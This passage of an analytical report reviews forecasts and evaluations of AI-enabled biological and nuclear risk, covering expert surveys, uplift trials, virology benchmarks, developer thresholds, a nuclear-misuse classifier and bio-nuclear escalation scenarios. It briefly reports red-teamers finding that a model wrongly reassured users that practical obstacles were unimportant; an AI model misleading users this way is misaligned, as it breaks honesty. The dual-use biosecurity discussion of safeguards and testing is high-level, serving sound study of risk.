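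Researchers at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, later asked 30 experts 54 questions about each of twelve military technologies, then used a machine-learning program to group technologies with similar effects. The groupings help with comparison, but technologies with similar effects don't necessarily make each other more dangerous.

### The Lugar Survey

Senator Richard Lugar asked experts directly for probabilities. He and Sam Nunn had created the American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and he hoped a survey would draw attention to such work. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported answers from 85 of the 132 experts he contacted. He recruited from the political left and right, excluded officials then serving in the administration, and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

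The table shows the median estimate for each kind of attack, with the average in brackets. The nuclear question covered any attacker, while the others were about terrorists.

| Type of attack | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

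The median estimate for chemical risk did not rise when the forecast period doubled, which is possible but odd. About 79 per cent of respondents said their country spent too little on preventing the spread of these weapons, and none said it spent too much. They may have been right, but respondents who agree this much on policy may also share assumptions about the threat.

Nearly twenty years later, Booker and colleagues re-examined the results and found that most experts had answered nearly every question, though none could have been an expert on all of them. Working from the published charts, they estimated that the type of weapon and the time period explained only 8 per cent of the variation in the answers. Lugar's team had not recorded the experts' reasoning, which might have explained the rest.

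Answers also clustered at or just above 50 per cent. About 12 per cent of probability estimates fell between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with roughly 4 per cent in each of the ranges on either side. Some respondents may have written "50 per cent" to mean they had no idea. If so, their answers raised the averages without reflecting a belief that an attack was as likely as not.

The reanalysis also contains a small statistical error. Lugar's experts split 55 to 45 per cent on whether terrorists were more likely to build a nuclear weapon or to acquire a finished one. Booker and colleagues correctly treat this as statistically indistinguishable from an even split, given 82 respondents, but they say that 57 to 43 would have been a real difference. By a standard test, the majority would have to be just over 60 per cent to differ significantly from an even split. The error does not affect their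 main criticisms.

Lugar's warning about the survey's limits had little effect on the people who cited the survey. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that mentioned it, and 105 of them used or repeated it without serious criticism. Only 14 of the 94 documents that gave specific results mentioned how widely the answers varied. The survey had little apparent influence on federal policy, although officials in New York and California cited it in presentations about disaster planning.

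Booker and colleagues recommend running several independent studies, publishing the data and planning for misuse of the results. They also doubt that asking for the probability of an attack is worthwhile, and would rather ask which path to nuclear war is most likely and how governments could block it. Such answers are probably more informative, but they would not help an official decide how to divide spending between dangers.

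### Why separate risks are hard to add

Separate forecasts for a nuclear event and a biological one are not enough to calculate the chance of at least one happening. If the nuclear event has a 10 per cent chance and the biological one 20 per cent, the chance of at least one is 30 per cent minus the chance of both, which depends on how the events are related.

| How the events are related | At least one | Both | Nuclear event, if the biological one occurs |
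|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28% | 2% | 10% |
| The nuclear event occurs only alongside the biological one | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| They exclude each other | 30% | 0% | 0% |

A close link between the two dangers makes a double crisis more likely but lowers the chance of at least one event, because the dangers overlap. An analyst who asked only about "any attack" could therefore conclude that linked dangers were safer than separate ones. To learn about the double crisis, the analyst has to ask the experts how likely the nuclear event would be if the biological one happened.

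Lugar's report acknowledges that the four estimates could not simply be compounded, because the risks were not independent. It then puts the combined risk of an attack as high as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48 and 67 per cent, so the figures may come from the calculation that the report ruled out. Without that assumption, the same medians are consistent with a combined risk anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent over five years, and from 40 to 95 per cent over ten.

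None of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time of the reanalysis, but a decade without an attack is only weak evidence against forecasts like these. If the medians were right and the risks independent, there was a 52 per cent chance of no attack in five years and a 33 per cent chance of none in ten. Booker and colleagues were therefore too harsh in judging the experts to be poor predictors. So was Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, which had written earlier that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid.

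Lugar also asked how many countries would join the nuclear club, which is a better test of the panel's forecasts than the question about the risk of a nuclear attack. The median answer for the next ten years was four. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and no other country is known to have joined by 2015. Only eight of the 77 respondents had expected fewer than two. This is evidence that the panel leaned towards alarm, but only 13 later documents cited the question, while 51 cited the ten-year risk of an attack.

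### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional questions to study AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked respondents for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how that estimate would change if AI systems gained any of 13 abilities.

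In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the most capable models proprietary and hard to trick, and major economies made companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would undo about nine-tenths of the increase, but these are demanding assumptions. The safeguards would be weaker if anyone could download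 a comparable model or order from a supplier in a country without screening.

A conditional forecast also does not estimate cause and effect. Passing the virology test early might mean AI was improving quickly in many other ways, and an expert could raise the risk estimate for that reason. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent therefore does not measure how much danger the tested ability would add by itself.

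Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5 per cent estimate had therefore been met before the study came out.

A later panel did not put the risk that much higher. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was known. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the panels were different, but people may also overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds, or the test may have seemed less important once AI had passed it.

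This second panel made the opposite mistake about AI, overestimating how much it would help beginners with laboratory tasks. Its members predicted the results of a trial in which beginners used either AI or only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 per cent would complete the three main tasks with AI and 12 per cent with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

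The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40 and 30 per cent, compared with 16 and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is at first. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, so the gaps between them are uncertain.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change is reasonable because the risk also includes accidents and attacks by skilled people, which depend little on whether AI can teach a beginner.

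The median does not show how widely the panel disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. The range was much narrower in the second round, but by then participants had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts, so some may have learned from the trial while others followed the group.

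Parry and colleagues also asked how future results would change the risk estimate. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. Recording these estimates in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The panel expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. Given how far the first panel underestimated AI on the written test, those figures could easily be too low.

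### Horizon scans

Analysts use horizon scanning to identify developments that may matter soon, usually without assigning them probabilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) plans to conduct a scan on AI and biology every six months. According to NTI, each scan draws on about 10 to 20 experts from universities, industry and policy, and a working group reviews the draft.

In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran described the first scan, for the winter of 2025–26. Teran expected that over the next 6 to 18 months, automated laboratories would spread and AI agents would work more closely with biological software. Some systems would design proteins or genomes, test them and use the results to improve the next design, with little human involvement. Teran thought language models would probably run biological projects at least as well as human experts within two to five years.

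In the first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran also identified poor data, the complexity of biology and AI's difficulty in going beyond its training data as limits on progress. Teran reported that by spring 2026, AI tools that write and run code had matured enough to open computational biology to many more researchers. The automated laboratory in Shanghai also fits the winter forecast.

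Teran compares the scan to a weather forecast, but weather forecasters give a percentage chance of rain and learn the next day whether it rained. A prediction that automated laboratories "will proliferate" has no number, so almost any growth would seem to confirm it. NTI could fix this by estimating, for example, how many such laboratories will be taking outside orders by a certain date.

Regular scans can show how expectations change if the panel stays much the same. *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020* produced a very different list of issues from a similar exercise in 2017. Its organisers attributed this partly to changes in the field, but also to a more diverse panel, better methods and a broader definition of bioengineering. The earlier exercise, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, had drawn only on researchers in Britain and the United States.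 NTI invites previous participants back each time, which should make its scans easier to compare.

### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

In October 2026 Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper contains nine predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen.

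These predictions describe how an attack would happen, so a first attack that unfolded differently would count against them, while years without an attack would not count for or against them. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone predicted the attackers would use an AI model downloaded to their own computer. Evidence that they had used a company's online chatbot would refute that prediction.

That evidence could be hard to get. Attackers might destroy the computer, or investigators might find AI conversations but be unable to tell whether they made any difference. People would also need to agree beforehand on what "major" and "AI-enabled" mean. Under a loose definition, an attack could count as AI-enabled even if the attacker used a chatbot only to translate a web page, and the predictions could then be judged by the wrong event.

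The first attack would also test all nine predictions at once. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all nine were right would be only about 4 per cent, and two or three misses would be normal. A single attack with unusual features could also make several predictions wrong together, so the final score would be weaker evidence of the authors' judgement than the results of nine separate tests.

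### What expert agreement is worth

Estimates of very rare events are almost impossible to check. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. The chance of seeing none in 50 years is 86 per cent under the first estimate and 47 per cent under the second. Half a century without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

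Agreement among experts does not make up for this, because their errors may share a source, as they did in the estimates of Iraq's weapons. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of 85 experts' estimates is about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates. Nobody knows the true correlation for Lugar's panel, but adding more people with similar backgrounds would not have helped much.

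Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Before the results were known, this group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel. The group's success on an easier question is a reason to lean slightly towards its lower figure, but predicting how beginners will do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting whether anyone will cause an epidemic.

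Agreement on narrower points is probably more useful than agreement on the overall risk. All the groups in that study thought the danger would grow if AI gave beginners more practical skill. An official could use that finding to decide which trials to pay for even if the 0.3 per cent figure were off by a factor of ten.

Analysts could also ask experts more questions whose answers will soon be known. Someone studying a combined biological and nuclear crisis might ask whether, within the next two years, a nuclear-armed government will publicly accuse a rival of causing an outbreak. Analysts could score the forecasts at the end of that period, and the experts' reasons might show how they expect one crisis to lead to the other.

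## Trials and tests of AI systems

Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The written test measures what a model can answer, and the laboratory trial measured what people could do with the answers. Other tests fall between the two. Tests that are closer to real work generally cost more and have fewer participants.

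### Written questions and expert probing

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written test that asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, reports a score of 58 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

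Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 per cent and Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59 per cent, which reversed their order. Scores from different companies may not be comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer's account of its own model, omits the 172 of 279 questions that need an image. It also notes that the test excludes openly hazardous material, so a high score shows relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack. The separate Human Pathogen Capabilities Test contains similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

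Other automated tests involve longer tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two planning exercises about acquiring a pathogen, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Another test measures whether a model can get dangerous genetic material past the screening that suppliers use. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

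In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a version of a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's panel scored the help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The panel was so small that replacing one member could change the result considerably.

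Red teaming can also uncover weaknesses that a written test would miss. The reviewers found that some of the model's quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that others were guesses. The model also tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were unimportant until someone challenged it. Experts knew when to challenge it, so their results are a poor guide to what a beginner would achieve.

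Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial by July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. But a plan can contain mistakes that nobody discovers until someone tries to carry it out.

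*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested beginners on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models often scored higher alone than the beginners did using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Few studies have tested whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work, and most of those involved ten people or fewer. The largest is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict. It recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. About 81 per cent were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

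The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

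The five tasks were a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy. The researchers registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
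|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the last row falls below that, and it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers also tested several tasks, and if AI had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time. Still, the benefit for growing cells may well be real, since the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

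Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that AI helped at least a little at 85.5 per cent. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. These comparisons largely count the same people, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be.

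### How much help the trial could have missed

For the three central tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI made success about two and a half times as likely. For example, true success rates of 3.5 per cent without AI and 9 per cent with it would be just about compatible with the results.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the actual rates were much lower. At those lower rates, the researchers estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 per cent. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gives beginners no uplift, but it is strong evidence against the 40 per cent success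 rate that the researchers expected with AI, at least for these models, tasks and beginners.

Unlike an attacker, participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. However, they could not study outside the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the leading models could do.

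The models have also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to the AI group only about two weeks before the trial ended, and companies have released several more generations since. During the trial, the models often made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, which held people back in the DNA task. Newer systems can check such work with specialised software, and people have had more practice using AI. The trial is best treated as a baseline for mid-2025. Measuring how much late-2026 models help beginners would require another trial.

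### Why AI can beat virologists and still not help beginners much

OpenAI's o3, which had outscored expert virologists on the VCT, was one of the models available in the laboratory trial. The two results can both be right, because experts wrote the VCT questions in technical language and included the details needed for an answer, whereas a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe the problem and recognise a bad answer.

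Many participants also used AI in a limited way. Although much laboratory work depends on visual cues, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the models a picture. But those who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. Watching someone do a task may convey some tacit knowledge.

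An invented example shows how much AI's benefit can depend on the user. Suppose success requires both good advice and the skill to act on it. A beginner gets good advice from the internet 50 per cent of the time and from AI 90 per cent of the time, but has only a 10 per cent chance of acting on it correctly. AI then raises the beginner's chance of success from 5 to 9 per cent, a difference that a trial of this size would probably not detect. For a trained technician with an 80 per cent chance of acting on the same advice correctly, AI would raise the chance of success from 40 to 72 per cent.

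The ratio is the same for both, but the technician gains 32 percentage points and the beginner only four. A trial limited to beginners could therefore miss the people AI helps most. Repeating the laboratory trial with people who have a year or two of training would be useful, especially since states and organised groups can recruit them.

### AI tools built for biology

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. In their 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the National Academies concluded that these tools could not design a new virus capable of causing an epidemic. Scientists understood too little about what makes a pathogen spread or cause severe disease, and had too little good data to train a model to predict either.

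The Academies also found that no available tool could design a working new virus of any kind from scratch. That finding soon needed revision, because the team at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of its 16 new, working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and are much simpler than those that cause epidemics in people, so the result did not overturn the Academies' conclusion about epidemics.

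General-purpose models can now do some of the work of specialised tools. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that proteins based on designs by its GPT-6.2 model showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 85.1 per cent on the company's own test of designing binding proteins, up from 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is better. Binding to a target is only one step towards a medicine, and an even smaller part of what a biological weapon would require.

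The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines general-purpose models that operate specialised tools. Someone who cannot use a protein-design program may be able to ask an AI agent to run it. A safety test that gives the model no tools would miss this, as would a test of the program alone. The Forum also notes that some tools pose more risk than others. It concentrates on those that help design or optimise biological material or plan experiments, and sets aside many that only classify data or check its quality.

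A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 13 of the 57 highest-performing biological tools it assessed (23 per cent) had high potential for misuse, and that eight of those 13 (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. Developers can't easily withdraw an open-source tool once others have downloaded it. The report also cites a broader count of 375 tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Many of the 375 may not need them, so the count doesn't show how many dangerous tools lack protection.

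RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the 57 tools in an index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* is a later project on the same subject.

RAND took another approach in February 2026, when it published a method for scoring what someone might use AI to do to a virus, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Biological Design* (2026). The method covers five functions of a virus, including which hosts it can infect and how it spreads. It gives one score for how severe a change would be and another for how much technical ability an actor would need to make it, but it doesn't score how likely anyone is to try. Separate scores are useful because a severe change that only a leading laboratory could make calls for different precautions from a milder one that an amateur could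 make. Analysts can also revise the ability score as AI improves without changing the severity score.

Restricting these tools can also slow useful research. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, better mRNA design and improved cell therapies among the benefits of combining AI with biotechnology.

### Where developers set their thresholds

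Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain and then use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could rely on it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

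Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same judgement the company made about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it assumes that its more capable models have. This is reasonable even though the 2025 laboratory trial found little benefit for beginners, because the models have improved since then and wrongly assuming that a model is harmless could be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

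The CB-2 decision relies more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) reports that in tests Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. The company had been less sure about Mythos 5. It called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 much less clear than its earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

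One exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests that AI can already make up for much missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and their teams scored slightly higher on average. But the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a plant disease specialist, and the best team without one beat a team with one on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Since no team worked without AI, their opinion is the only evidence of how much the model helped.

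*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a similar exercise with Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

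ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic used to describe the CB-2 threshold in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now asks whether a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher threshold, so decisions made before and after the change may not be comparable.

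Safeguards do not follow the thresholds exactly. Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2, but Anthropic gave it broader restrictions on dual-use biology than it gives other models that have reached only CB-1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making decisions about safeguards more systematic, with warning levels based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model can reduce. Outsiders could then also check something more specific than whether a model can replace a rare expert.

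Anthropic currently runs most of the tests on its models and makes the final decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, recommends more third-party evaluation. Outside evaluators might reach the same conclusion, but they would not be testing a product they plan to release.

Developers also change safeguards after release, which complicates testing. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology.

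SecureBio now tests models regularly with 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to highly dangerous. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent. The change helps researchers, but it also shows that the results of safeguard tests can go out of date within weeks.

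### Nuclear misuse and the limits of secrecy

There is much less public evidence on nuclear misuse. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten biological tests but covers nuclear risks in less than a page, and the Mythos 5.1 card has no nuclear section. However, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since April 2024 to assess whether Claude could help someone develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic has not published detailed results.

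The best-documented product of this work is a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmless or potentially dangerous. *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published by Anthropic, describes how Anthropic and NNSA built it. After testing Claude in a secure environment for a year, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked the results.

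The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported as 96 per cent accuracy. Since every mistake was a missed dangerous prompt, about 73 per cent of the test prompts must have been dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2), whereas nearly all conversations in real use are harmless.

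Even a low rate of false alarms matters when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but if it also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A test with no false alarms in 100 harmless prompts could not rule out a 1 per cent rate, because by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

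When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it raised false alarms about conversations on events in the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These are encouraging signs about how well Anthropic can detect misuse, but they don't show how much Claude would help someone who avoided detection.

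NNSA could not share all it knew about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. If NNSA left a type of question off its list because it was too sensitive, Anthropic might not know that the classifier missed it. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test because they have neither the list nor the prompts.

Analysts would also struggle to write a nuclear equivalent of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). American law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a university and has never seen a government document. Publishing a good set of questions and answers could therefore be illegal as well as dangerous. A government could instead test models in secret and publish only a broad rating, but people would have to trust the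 rating without seeing the evidence.

The lack of public tests is less worrying for nuclear weapons than it would be for biological ones, because instructions can't replace weapons-usable material. It would still be useful to know whether AI could help a state that already has nuclear facilities, since such a state may lack expertise more than material.

### Tests of combined abilities

No published test appears to measure a model's biological, nuclear and cyber abilities together. Anthropic's system cards report biological and cyber tests in separate chapters, with different tasks and different standards for concern. The company also runs separate programmes for biologists and cybersecurity specialists who want fewer restrictions. Yet a single model has both sets of abilities, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both kinds of access for Mythos 5.2.

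Some attacks would require both biological and cyber skills. To tamper with a drug factory, as in Sherwood-Randall's example, an attacker would have to break into its computers and know which changes would make the medicine harmful. If the two parts depend on the same skill, such as planning long tasks, multiplying a model's success rates at each would understate its chance of managing both, as with the steps of an event tree. Separate tests can't show whether the parts share a skill, so a model could fall below the biological and cyber thresholds and still be dangerous at work that combines them.

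The screening test that Anthropic plans to drop is perhaps the closest existing example, because it tests biological design against a computerised defence. A better test could use a mock factory that makes a harmless product. One team would try to alter the product unnoticed while another tried to detect the change, and each team would work both with and without AI. Researchers could measure whether AI helped the attackers more than the defenders.

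Adding nuclear weapons to such a test would be much harder. The testers would need people who understood all three fields, including some with access to nuclear secrets, and could publish little about the nuclear part. It would be more practical to start by combining biology with cyber operations and, separately, testing whether AI agents could interfere with a simulated nuclear warning system. The second test would require no information about how to build a bomb.

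## How a biological crisis and a nuclear crisis could feed each other

No one can test how an outbreak would unfold during a nuclear standoff, so strategic analysts reason through scenarios. They describe a sequence of events, state what each step assumes, and look for relevant history or official doctrine. As in an event tree, each added step makes the whole sequence less likely, even as it makes the story more vivid, so a vivid scenario is not evidence of high risk. The method is better at finding the steps where a sequence would probably stop than at estimating the overall risk.

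### An outbreak blamed on a rival

The most direct route from an outbreak to a nuclear crisis runs roughly as follows:

1. An unfamiliar disease breaks out in a nuclear-armed state, or among its troops, during a confrontation with another nuclear power.
2. Officials notice the timing and suspect an attack.
3. They conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the rival was responsible.
4. They consider retaliation and put their forces on higher alert.
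5. The rival, which may know nothing about the outbreak, sees the alert and raises its own.

Much depends on attribution. Investigators compare the pathogen's genetic sequence with known strains, look for signs of engineering, trace the earliest patients and check the results against intelligence. This can take far longer than a military crisis lasts. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, killing five people. The FBI had the letters, the spores and a domestic crime scene, but took nearly seven years to name a culprit, an army scientist who died before trial. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The government has since taken steps to shrink or close the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, according to War on the Rocks.

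Governments can accuse each other of causing an outbreak long before there is evidence of its origin. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan, and within weeks President Trump said he had seen evidence that it came from a laboratory there. In 2021 American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but split over whether it had a natural origin or escaped from a laboratory.

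A military crisis can also change how officials interpret the same evidence. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that an outbreak is an attack at 5 per cent, then receives laboratory results that are ten times as likely after an attack as in a natural outbreak. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance of an attack rises to about 34 per cent. An analyst who started at 30 per cent, because the two countries were close to war, would reach 81 per cent from the same results. The second analyst's conclusion depends as much on the crisis as on the laboratory results, although the higher starting estimate is reasonable because an attacker might well choose such a moment.

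In an essay for Paxton's collection, Gregory Lewis describes how a third country could attack one rival and plant evidence against another, hoping that the two will fight. He also points out that the proof needed before retaliating depends on the victim. The United States could retaliate alone once it had convinced itself who was responsible, but a weaker state would have to convince its allies or the wider world.

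There is good reason to doubt that an accusation would lead to nuclear war. The American and Chinese accusations of 2020 did not produce a military crisis. In 2022, while fighting in Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work there. The UN Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. An epidemic also develops over days or weeks and can't destroy missiles in their silos, so a government has little reason to retaliate before it knows more.

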